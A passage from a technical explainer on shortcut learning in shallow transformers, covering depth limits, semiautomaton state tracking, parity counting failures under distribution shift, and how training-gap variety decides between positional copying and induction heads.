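# Shortcut learning in shallow transformers and why it produces poor out-of-distribution generalisation

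## Layers, shortcuts and tests outside the training distribution

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system fits its training examples with a rule that works for those examples but fails elsewhere. A standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them, and so misses a cow on a beach. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, also learn shortcuts, and researchers can study this under controlled conditions by training small transformers on artificial tasks. Much of this research concerns transformers with few layers. The number of layers limits how many steps a network can compute one after another. A plausible hypothesis is that a network with too few layers for the intended rule will learn one that needs fewer steps and fails on unfamiliar inputs. Testing this requires separate evidence about which rules the network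 can compute and which rules it learns in training.

### One pass through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in artificial tasks, single symbols such as 0 and 1. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training (512 of them in the original base model). Attention, the transformer's central operation, ignores the order of its inputs, so the network adds a second vector, which encodes the token's position, to the first.

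Each layer then works in two stages. Attention comes first and carries information between positions. Every position computes three new vectors from the one it holds: a query, a key and a value. The product of position i's query and position j's key gives a score for how much j matters to i, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Position i receives the average of the values under those weights:

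oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Equal weights give an average, which is the share of 1s in the sequence if the values mark which positions hold a 1. When the weight on position j is close to one and the rest are close to zero, the same formula performs a lookup, copying position j's value to position i. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. The original design had eight. Most language models also set the weights for later positions to zero, so that each position uses only itself and earlier positions.

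The second stage is a feedforward network, a small calculation that the layer applies "to each position separately and identically". It can turn a count into the answer "odd" or "even", but it cannot bring in information from another position. Both stages add their results to the position's existing vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe attention heads as moving information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into probabilities for the possible outputs.

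Training begins with random weights. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, which is high when the network gives the right outputs low probability. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the 2017 base transformer was trained for 100,000 such steps. The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, not on how the network produced them.

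### How many steps in a row

Within a layer, all positions compute at once from the previous layer's vectors. A result computed at one position in layer 3 can therefore reach other positions only in layer 4 or later. A network with L layers can chain at most L exchanges between positions in one pass, regardless of input length. Recurrent networks, the older design, process tokens one at a time, so n tokens take n dependent steps. The transformer lacks this growing chain of steps, in exchange for parallel training. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes the graph of a transformer's computations as growing with the square of the input length but getting no deeper.

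The limit is visible in very small models. Elhage and colleagues explain that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the present one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With a single attention layer, the prediction can also depend on one earlier token at a time. An induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers, because each position must first receive a record of the token before it, and then a later layer searches those records.

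Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, chained such lookups together. Take the letters b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last letter is a. The previous a is the sixth letter and is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The previous b is the fourth letter and is followed by c, so two hops lead to c. A transformer can make k hops without taking them one after another. All positions can find their own first hop at the same time, and later layers can join two one-hop links into a two-hop link, then two of those into a four-hop link. With this kind of doubling, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops. Trained networks came close to this formula. On sequences of 100 letters, networks with four, five and six layers handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops, respectively.

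A transformer is therefore shallow for a given task when it has few layers compared with the number of sequential steps in the plain solution. GPT-3, with 96 layers, is shallow for a calculation whose plain solution takes a thousand steps, while a two-layer model is not shallow for a single lookup. A shallow model can still solve the task, as the six-layer network did with sixteen hops.

The number of layers a transformer needs depends on input length as well as the kind of task. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for up to about 440,000. If a standard conjecture about parallel computation is true, no transformer of fixed depth can recognise every regular language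 on strings of every length.

All results of this kind assume limits on the width of the network. Sanford and colleagues point out that without such limits, one position could collect the whole input and leave the rest of the computation to its feedforward network, so depth would hardly matter. The proofs that depth is necessary also rely on unproved conjectures. According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, it is still an open question whether composing functions in general requires depth proportional to the number of functions. Finally, the limit applies only to a single pass. A model can avoid it by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, as the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes.

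A proof that a transformer can solve a task shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, and training often failed to find a solution that someone could construct by hand. The study's four-layer transformers did not master two hops as inputs grew to size 256, although four layers are enough in theory and the four-layer networks of Sanford and colleagues managed four hops. The two experiments differ in input length and training data, among other things, so depth alone cannot explain the gap.

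### What makes a rule a shortcut

The usual definition of shortcut learning comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. It used location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere.

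Here, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often it produces each kind of input. New examples from the same source are in-distribution, and examples from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The error err(g, p) is the probability that rule g gives a wrong answer on an input drawn from distribution p. For a shortcut, err(g, p_train) is close to zero but err(g, p_test) is not, while the correct answer to each input is the same under both distributions.

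A copying task shows how little we can tell from the training score. The input is a row of five letters whose last letter has already appeared once, and the correct answer is the letter that followed it the first time. Suppose that in training the earlier appearance is always at the start of the row.

| | Input | Copy what followed the earlier occurrence (intended) | Copy the letter three places before the last |
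|---|---|---|---|
| Training | k m r s k | m | m |
| Training | p t b d p | t | t |
| Training | f c g h f | c | c |
| Test | r s k m k | m | s |

Both rules score 100% in training. They agree on every row that the source can produce, so neither more training rows nor a held-out test set from the same source would separate them. They also have the same loss if they give their answers with equal confidence, so something other than the training score must determine which rule the network learns. The test row uses only letters from the first training row, but the repeated letter is in a new position. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a training set with the same flaw. Two gaps in each sequence are always equal, so a rule that copies by position reaches 100% training accuracy but fails on test sequences with unequal gaps.

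Shortcut learning is a different failure from ordinary overfitting and much harder to catch. An overfitted rule is right on the training examples but wrong on fresh examples from the same source, so a held-out test exposes it. A shortcut also works on fresh examples from that source, so it passes the test.

Memorisation, or storing inputs with their answers, usually leads to overfitting, but not always. A full table of the 256 strings of eight binary digits makes no mistakes, whereas a table of 65,000 strings of 40 digits gives almost no information about the rest of the roughly 1.1 trillion. Altabaa and colleagues give this as a reason to test models on inputs of increasing size, which no table of fixed size can cover. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a student who learns the history book by rote and does very well in a multiple-choice exam because the exam stays so close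 to the book.

A correct but unusual method is not a shortcut in this sense. For example, one can find out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by going through it and flipping a switch at every 1, or by adding up all the 1s at once and checking whether the total is odd. Both methods are right for every string. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) call the second method a "shortcut" in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, but they mean a computation with far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols, which can be exactly correct.

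The definition depends on an intended rule, which the data do not specify. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The location rule was consistent with the star and moon pictures. A network that follows it has learned something and generalises it, but not in the way its designers wanted.

### Three ways to leave the training distribution

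In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) sorted more than 400 papers by several criteria, including the kind of shift between training and test data. Most of the tests that matter for shallow transformers involve covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y|x), the relation of answers to inputs, stays the same. A model may cope with one kind of change in the inputs and fail under another.

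A test on unseen combinations uses parts that all occurred in training, but never together in this way. Suppose a model learns three operations on strings: reverse, double, and drop the first letter. It trains on "reverse, then double", "double, then drop" and "drop, then reverse". The test asks for "reverse, then drop", which turns abc into ba. The difficulty of such a test depends on the parts. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports an experiment on chains of binary-number operations, in which the researchers held out one pair of operations at a time. Accuracy on the chains seen in training was between 88% and 94% whichever pair was missing, and gave no indication of how much accuracy on the missing pair would vary. That accuracy ranged from 73.2% down to 28.2% in four cases that the paper picks out. The worst of these began with a right shift, which removes the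 last digit, so different inputs can give the same result. According to the paper, such an operation allows approximate rules to fit all the chains seen in training.

A test set can differ from the training data only in how often each kind of input appears. Liu and colleagues trained a model to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, on strings of 40 random digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Such strings usually contain about twenty 1s, and only about one in 900 contains thirty or more, although every possible string has some chance of turning up. On test strings of the same length, accuracy fell sharply as the number of 1s moved away from twenty. Errors on rare inputs barely lower a model's training score, but they lower its test score much more when the test makes those inputs common.

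Longer inputs are the most common test. For example, a model trained to check brackets on strings as short as (()) is then tested on (()())(). Altabaa and colleagues trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, with three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random starts for each. Deciding which of two symbols is in the majority and following a single hop both carried over to the longest inputs. But no model in the length test solved bracket strings with limited nesting as inputs grew, although four-layer transformers learned that task well when training and test inputs had the same size.

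These changes often occur together. A random binary string of 80 digits has about forty 1s, so a model could fail on it because of unfamiliar positions or an unfamiliar count, and researchers cannot tell which from the score. They have to vary one thing at a time. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) did this by training models on inputs of a single length and a single structure, then varying each independently. Results were nearly perfect in distribution but collapsed out of distribution, and changes of structure did more damage than changes of length.

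A failed OOD test is also not enough to establish a shortcut, because the definition requires a high in-distribution score as well. The transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed to fit even their training data on the odd-or-even task, which points to a problem with the training process, so they had no rule to carry over to other data. The models of Liu and colleagues got further on the same task, with the correct running answer supplied at every position.

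### Why the tasks are artificial

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented tasks that use bits, brackets, rows of letters or made-up operations. With natural language, it is hard to say what the intended rule is and even harder to know what a model has already seen. Hupkes and colleagues note that the training data of very large language models are often secret, so a test case that seems new may not be. With generated data, the experimenter writes the rule, controls how often each kind of input occurs, and decides what to leave out of training. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) justifies generated data in the same way, because a clean test of unseen combinations requires every word and sentence structure to be on the correct side of the split between training and test data.

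Even then, a good score can mislead. The same paper examined a transformer that did reasonably well on unseen combinations, and found that the part of the network that generalised best relied partly on features other than syntax. An OOD test can show that a model doesn't follow the intended rule. A good score is evidence that the model does follow it only to the extent that the test distinguishes that rule from the alternatives, and nobody can list all the alternatives in advance.

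The choice of tests also introduces some selection bias. Geirhos and colleagues recommend, as one criterion for a good OOD test, that most current models do poorly on it. This is sensible for building benchmarks, but a collection of tests chosen this way will contain more failures than a fair sample of new situations would, and the size of a drop on such a test is little guide to how often shortcuts cause trouble in practice. Artificial data cannot be used to estimate how often natural data contain shortcuts, because the experimenter put the shortcuts there.

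Extrapolating from small models to large ones is the least secure step. Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of their tasks to five pretrained language models, with written-out reasoning switched off. The small transformers had learned the majority task and generalised to inputs eight times as long as any in training, but none of the five language models solved it at size 128. When the task was to decide whether a graph contains a given edge, the small transformers failed and at least one language model succeeded. Both groups are transformers, so the difference must come from size, data and training, which a small model trained from scratch on one artificial task does not reproduce.

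## Counting instead of tracking a state

To tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a network can flip a switch at every 1, which takes as many consecutive steps as the string has digits, or it can add up all the 1s at once. Liu and colleagues asked which kind of method a transformer learns when it has far fewer layers than the input has symbols, and how well that method works on unfamiliar inputs. Their tasks all share a form that covers parity, bracket matching, movement on a board and many other processes with limited memory.

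That form is the semiautomaton, a machine with a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

For parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd), the two states are "even" and "odd". The symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the symbol 1 switches it. Starting from even, the input 0 1 1 0 1 takes the machine through even, odd, even, even and odd. A Rubik's Cube is also a semiautomaton, with face turns as symbols and an enormous number of states. To simulate a semiautomaton on T symbols, a network must output the state after each symbol.

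### Fewer layers than symbols

A recurrent network can follow the rule directly by storing the current state and updating it at each symbol. A transformer with T layers could imitate this using one layer per symbol. Liu and colleagues define a computational shortcut as a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, that simulate the semiautomaton exactly with depth o(T), so the number of layers divided by T approaches zero as T grows.

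Some computational shortcuts are useless in practice because they need very wide networks. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers could store the answers for all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, or ten layers could each handle ten symbols by lookup. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for networks whose width grows at most polynomially with the sequence length T.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length T. The construction works with changes of state instead of states. Each input symbol stands for a table that gives the next state for each current state. For parity, the table for 1 is "even to odd, odd to even", and the table for 0 leaves both states alone. Looking up each result of the earlier table in the later one combines the two into a single table.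 Because the grouping of the tables doesn't matter as long as they stay in order, the network doesn't have to work from left to right.

In a string of eight symbols, the first layer combines the table at position 8 with the one at position 7. The second layer combines the result with the table at position 6, which by then covers symbols 5 and 6, so the table at position 8 now covers symbols 5 to 8. The third layer combines that with the table at position 4, which covers symbols 1 to 4, so the table at position 8 covers all eight. All other positions do the same in parallel. In general, attention in layer l fetches the table from 2^(l−1) places back, and the feedforward network combines the two. Applying the finished table to the starting state gives the answer.

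This takes ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, which is 7 for 100 symbols and 10 for 1,000. The same doubling lets a transformer join sixteen hops in a few layers. Two attention heads per layer are enough, and the feedforward network needs a width of about |Q|², whatever the length of the input.

### Counters, memory cells and walls

One layer of averaging and feedforward calculation is enough for parity, but the average depends on position as well as on the number of 1s. The share of 1s at position t is the number so far divided by t, so four 1s give 0.4 at position 10 but 0.1 at position 40. Liu and colleagues correct for this in their construction by adding a dummy token at the start, which absorbs just enough attention to make the divisor the same at every position. A trained network may or may not find such a correction.

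Counting is enough for parity because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. In slides on the same work, Liu and colleagues give an example where order does matter. A car on a ring road with four stops, numbered 0 to 3, either drives one stop on (D) or makes a U-turn (U). For the input D D D U D D U U D, a network can first count the U-turns before each D to get the car's direction, which is forward for the first three drives and backward for the last three. It can then add up the signed moves, 3 − 3 = 0, to find that the car is back at its starting point. This turns the order-dependent task into two counting tasks, with the second using the results of the first.

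In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem that every finite semiautomaton can be broken down into simple components, each of which passes its results on to later ones. For a large class of semiautomata, called solvable, two kinds of component are enough: counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps, and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. One transformer layer can handle a counter by spreading its attention evenly, and another can handle a memory cell by concentrating its attention on the latest write. Liu and colleagues used this to extend the approach to all solvable semiautomata, proving that a transformer can simulate any of them with O(|Q|² log |Q|) layers, regardless of the length of the input. The proof shows that such a transformer exists but offers little as a practical design, because the feedforward width it uses grows doubly exponentially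 with the number of states.

For some tasks, attention allows even fewer layers. In the gridworld task, a player stands on one of n squares in a row, and each symbol is a step left or right. A step into a wall has no effect. The final square can be found without first working out the player's square before each step. With four squares, a start on square 1 and the moves L R L L R R R R L L, a running sum that ignores the walls goes −1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. Reading back from the end, we find four different values (−1, 0, 1 and 2), as many as there are squares, once we reach the fifth move. The player must have been at a wall somewhere in this stretch. The most recent maximum or minimum in the stretch, whichever came later, shows when the player was at a wall and which wall it was. Here it is the maximum at the eighth move, so the player was then at the right-hand wall, on square 4.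 The remaining two steps left lead to square 2, which is correct.

The first layer computes the running sums, and the second layer's heads find the latest position of each nearby value. Two layers are therefore enough for any number of moves and squares, if the feedforward part includes an operation that selects a maximum.

Machines that are not solvable seem to need more layers as inputs grow. The smallest group that is not solvable consists of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, meaning those that take an even number of swaps. The evidence that depth must grow comes from two classes of problems in circuit theory. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. A transformer with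 fixed depth, polynomial width and numbers of O(log T) bits, where T is the input length, computes only functions in TC⁰, while tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a transformer could track these rearrangements at every length, the two classes would be equal.

Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but there appears to be no proof yet. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still states its results under the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Later that month Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. That proof concerns circuits that compute polynomials by addition and multiplication, and does not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

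Even if proven, the lower bound would rule out only a single fixed depth that works for all sequence lengths, so it would have little bearing on any particular experiment. For example, at 100 symbols, seven sufficiently wide layers can track rearrangements of five objects.

### What training found

To test whether training produces any of these solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with between 1 and 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the training labels gave the correct state after each symbol. Each network was trained on between 600,000 and 5 million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so it could not have succeeded by memorising answers. For every semiautomaton, the best network reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution.

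"Best" means the best of 20 training runs, and the typical run was often much worse. For some of the tasks, the smallest number of layers that reached 99%, and the median accuracy at that depth, were:

| Task | Is a fixed depth enough for all lengths? | Fewest layers for 99% | Median of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets nested up to four deep | yes | 1 | 98.8% |
| Nine squares in a row | yes | 2 | 100% |
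| Car on a ring road with four stops | yes | 3 | 99.7% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | 7 | 77.2% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | yes | 10 | 74.1% |
| All rearrangements of four objects | yes | 13 | 91.0% |
| All rearrangements of five objects | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | 13 | 91.2% |

Harder tasks took more layers, but the theoretical boundary between solvable and non-solvable machines is not visible at this length. The even rearrangements of five objects took fewer layers than those of four, although the five-object task contains the four-object one. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because each label gives the network more information when there are 60 possible states instead of 12. All rearrangements of five objects took thirteen layers, nearly twice the seven that the doubling construction uses, though the trained networks were narrower than the general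 version of that construction.

Two layers were enough to solve parity, but training did not find a solution reliably. The best two-layer run reached 99.8% accuracy, while the median run reached 83.0%. With twelve layers, the median was still only 86.4%. Some runs lost accuracy as training went on. Taking the best of 20 runs is reasonable for testing whether training can find a solution at all, but it overstates how well a single run is likely to do. Accuracy is also measured per position, so a network with 99% accuracy gets about one state wrong in every sequence of 100.

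A working network is evidence that some shallow solution can be learned, but it may not be the one described in the proof. In a four-layer network trained on the gridworld task, Liu and colleagues found a head in the first layer that spread its attention evenly, as a running sum requires, and heads in the last layer that concentrated on the latest visit to a wall. This matches their construction well. On the ring-road task, however, the network had not learned to compute the car's direction from the parity of its U-turns, according to their slides.

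### An answer for every total

In the construction for parity, the feedforward network stores "even" or "odd" separately for each total and has no general method for telling odd numbers from even ones. Liu and colleagues note that a feedforward unit that computes a sine wave would solve this, since it could continue the alternation indefinitely, but standard transformers don't have such units. A standard network therefore has to learn the answers from examples, and in random strings some totals appear much more often than others.

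In a string of 100 independent binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of 1s has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability of 80 or more 1s is about 6 in 10 billion. A million training strings will almost certainly include no such string, so the network would get no information from training about whether a final count of 80 is even or odd.

The tests with changed frequencies used networks trained on 40 digits, where extreme totals are less rare. A total of 32 or more, the same proportion as 80 in 100, has a probability of about 9 in 100,000, so a million training strings would include about 90 of them. The networks had probably seen these totals, though not often. A total would probably be missing from training only if it were about 36 or more, which has a probability of 1 in 11 million.

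Liu and colleagues also varied the probability of a 1 in the test strings from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell on both sides of 50%, just as it had when the number of 1s moved away from twenty. They take this as support for the idea that the networks count the 1s and then look up the answer.

The simplest version of this explanation, though, fits only the results for strings with many 1s. Accuracy was even worse at low counts than at high ones, yet a network that had learned one answer per total should have done well on strings with few 1s. It would have had ample practice with small totals, because the networks had to answer at every position and a training string with twenty 1s passes through every total from 0 to 20.

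They suggest that the networks had learned a connection between total and position. In training, a small total nearly always occurs near the start of a string, but in a test string with few 1s, the total stays small until the end. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training significantly improved performance at low counts, which supports this explanation. The arithmetic of attention also supports it. A network that uses the share of 1s without correcting for position has to learn answers for combinations of share and position. A share of 0.1 at position 40 is then as unfamiliar as a share of 0.9, which accounts for failures on both sides of 50%.

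It doesn't explain why the networks do worse on low counts. Swapping all 0s and 1s leaves the training distribution unchanged, so strings with four 1s are exactly as rare as strings with thirty-six. The difference must come from how the networks represent or use the two digits, which the tests don't show. The results fit a count tied to position better than a clean total followed by a lookup.

The networks also lost accuracy sharply on strings of length up to 128, in both parity and bracket matching. For parity, randomly shifting the position numbers improved accuracy greatly but did not make it perfect. The counting explanation predicts this, because shifts can expose the network to high position numbers but not to high totals.

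For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a single-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 128 units. It made no mistakes at any frequency of 1s or any length they tested.

### How a correct method becomes a shortcut

Counting the 1s is a correct method if the network knows the right answer for every total. A network that counts them but knows the right answers only for common totals has a shortcut in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues connect the two meanings of "shortcut" when they write that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts".

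To track the state of a switch, a network has to handle only four cases, because there are two states and two possible symbols for each. Nearly every training string contains all four. Counting to 40 instead involves 41 totals, and many more combinations if the answer also depends on position. The training data can therefore cover every case needed to track the state but leave out most of the totals. How well a network generalises thus depends on the intermediate values it computes, which the experimenter doesn't choose or see in the data.

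This also makes it harder to blame the failure on a lack of layers. The doubling construction needs only six layers for strings of 40 digits, and for parity its intermediate values are just two tables, "switch" and "leave alone". A network using it would have met both of them constantly in training, so a change in the frequency of 1s should do it no harm. The parity networks of Liu and colleagues had eight layers. They were deep enough for a robust parallel method but apparently learned a fragile one. Liu and colleagues themselves point to the doubling construction as a possible route to shortcuts that survive a change of distribution. Limited depth ruled out the step-by-step method within a single pass, but it did not force the networks to count. (Parity is also hard to learn because every digit affects the answer, which favours other rules during training.)

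Their remedy was to restore the step-by-step method with a scratchpad. The network receives alternating symbols and states, σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂ and so on. It is given the correct states during training, but during testing it predicts them one at a time and reads each prediction back as input. To find the next state, it needs only the previous state and the current symbol, which even a very shallow network can combine.

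The scratchpad alone didn't improve performance on longer strings. A network can ignore the written states and count as before, since counting also gives the right answers in training. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which shifts attention towards nearby tokens and so makes it difficult to add up the whole string. With both changes, the transformer kept perfect accuracy under changed frequencies and on longer inputs, as the LSTM did. This is good evidence that the failures came from the method the network had learned and not from a limit on what transformers can do. The network is slower with these changes, because it has to make one pass per symbol instead of working in parallel. Liu and colleagues left open whether a network can reliably learn a fast method that also generalises.

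### State tracking in larger models

Later work calls this kind of task "state tracking", and some of it studies pretrained language models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained or fine-tuned language models to predict where each of several objects ends up after a series of rearrangements. Across model sizes, architectures and types of pretraining, the models always learned one of two mechanisms, so the task alone did not determine which one they learned.

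A more direct approach is to look for the state inside the network. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes such a test for models that read about objects being moved between boxes. If a model updates a representation of all the boxes as it reads, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) should recover the contents of every box from the vector at the last token. A similar test for parity could check whether the vectors contain the running total, the state or both.

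*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests how far performance depends on the kind of state change. Its benchmark, StateBench, consists of lists of assignments to variables, at four levels of difficulty:

- Each variable keeps its first value.
- New values can overwrite old ones.
- A variable can change by an amount that is added to its current value, as in a counter.
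- Two variables can swap values.

The researchers first generated a list with swaps and derived the other three versions from it, so all four have the same number of variables and have assignments in the same positions. They trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000.

The transformers learned the first two levels within the training range but did not generalise perfectly beyond it. Those without position encodings got worse as soon as lists were longer than any in training, while those with rotary encodings, a common way of encoding relative position, lasted to about ten times that length. Gated DeltaNet models, which are recurrent, were perfect on the first three levels at every length. On swaps, they were perfect within the training range but failed on longer lists, even in the best case after about ten times the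 training length.

These results confirm the advantage of recurrence, but they also show that counting can't be the only reason transformers fail on longer inputs, because there is nothing to count when every variable keeps its first value.

The transformers did not fully learn the swaps even within the training range, although Liu and colleagues' transformers tracked rearrangements of five objects over 100 steps. One likely reason is the difference in feedback. StateBench gives the correct state only at the end of the list, whereas Liu and colleagues gave it after every symbol. When they hid a growing share of these states during training, their transformers became less accurate on rearrangements of five objects, while the LSTM was unaffected. Hiding states did not cause a similar drop in the transformers' accuracy on parity.

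The StateBench study also tested four commercial models without training them on the task: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All did well when variables kept their first value or took new ones. On counters and swaps, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Input length alone can't explain this difference, because the four levels are built from the same lists.

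## Copying by position instead of by content

In the StateBench lists where every variable keeps its first value, a network only has to find one earlier item and copy it. Attention can find an item by its content or by its position, and training data often allow both. *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, by Kawata, Song and colleagues, analyses how the variety of training sequences affects which method a small transformer learns.

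### The trigger task

A few of the tokens in the vocabulary are triggers. Each sequence contains one trigger, which appears twice, and the network has to predict that the token after its first appearance will also follow its second. All the other tokens are random non-triggers. In these two sequences, t is the trigger and k is the correct answer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Answer |
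|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | c | f | b | **t** | k | d | a | e | **t** | k |
| Test | c | **t** | k | f | b | d | a | e | **t** | k |

An induction head finds the earlier t and copies the token after it, which gives k in both rows.

The training row has three random tokens before the first trigger and three more between the k and the second trigger. These two gaps are equal in every training sequence. If both have length ℓ, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3, so the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2, the middle of the sequence. A network can therefore learn a positional shortcut, such as copying from position 5 whenever the sequence ends at position 9, without recognising the trigger. In the test row, the gaps are 1 and 5, so the shortcut copies b.

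The shortcut still works in training when the gap varies from one sequence to the next. If gaps range from 3 to 8, the second trigger is at position 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19, and the answer is at position 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 respectively. The network has to learn six pairs of positions instead of one, but once it has learned all six it still scores 100% in training. If varied gaps favour the induction head, the reason must therefore lie in how training proceeds.

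### What one gradient step does

Kawata and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. The vector at each position records three things: the position's number, its token and the token before it. The last position T gives position j the attention score

sⱼ = xⱼᵀ W x_T

where xⱼ and x_T are the two vectors and W is the key-query matrix. Each entry of W links one feature of the last position to one feature of position j. For example, one entry raises the score of position 5 when the sequence ends at position 9. Another raises the score of any position that comes right after a t when the last token is t.

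All weights start at zero, so every position receives the same attention, 1/T. Training then takes one large gradient step on each of two matrices. The first step changes the value matrix, which determines what each position contributes to the prediction. The correct answer always appears somewhere in the sequence, whereas any other non-trigger token appears only by chance. The step therefore strengthens the link from each token to itself, so every position now adds support for the token it holds and for the token before it.

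The second step changes W. More attention to a position helps if that position supports the correct answer. Position ℓ + 2 does so because it holds the answer, and position ℓ + 3 because it has a record of the token before it. To a first approximation, a training sequence changes W by

ΔW ∝ (1/T) · (x_{ℓ+2} + x_{ℓ+3}) x_Tᵀ

Features that vary at random, such as the identity of the answer, average out over many sequences, leaving the position numbers and the trigger. Their products include a positional link from the last position's number to position ℓ + 2, and a content link from the trigger to any position that follows the same trigger.

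A single sequence strengthens both links equally, but they add up differently across the training set. The positional link from 9 to 5 grows only when the gap is 3. The content link for a trigger grows whenever that trigger appears, whatever the gap. Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, N_trg the number of triggers, and T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3. Leaving out common factors, the strengths are:

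- Positional link for gap ℓ: q_ℓ / T(ℓ)
- Content link for one trigger: (1/N_trg) · Σ_ℓ q_ℓ / T(ℓ)

Longer sequences have less effect because each position starts with a smaller share of the attention.

With two triggers and a gap that is always 3, the positional link has strength 1/9 (0.111) and each content link has half that (0.056). If the gap is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, the strongest positional link falls to 1/6 × 1/9 (0.019), while each content link falls only to 0.038, which makes it twice as strong as the positional link.

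Kawata and colleagues plotted the key-query matrix for these two cases, using 16 tokens and two triggers. With a fixed gap, the link from position 9 to position 5 stood out, and the links between triggers were weak. With gaps from 3 to 8, the positional links were weak and spread out, and the trigger links dominated.

The theoretical analysis uses a learning rate so high that softmax gives nearly all the attention to the highest-scoring positions. As a result, if one link is clearly stronger, it almost completely determines the answer.

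### The max-sum ratio

The max-sum ratio measures how concentrated the training gaps are:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

The numerator represents the strongest positional link, and the denominator represents the content links of all triggers combined. The formula uses ℓ instead of T(ℓ), which changes the ratio by at most a constant factor.

If the gap is always 3, the sum has one term and R = 1. If gaps from 3 to 8 are equally likely, the shares cancel:

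R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 ≈ 0.27

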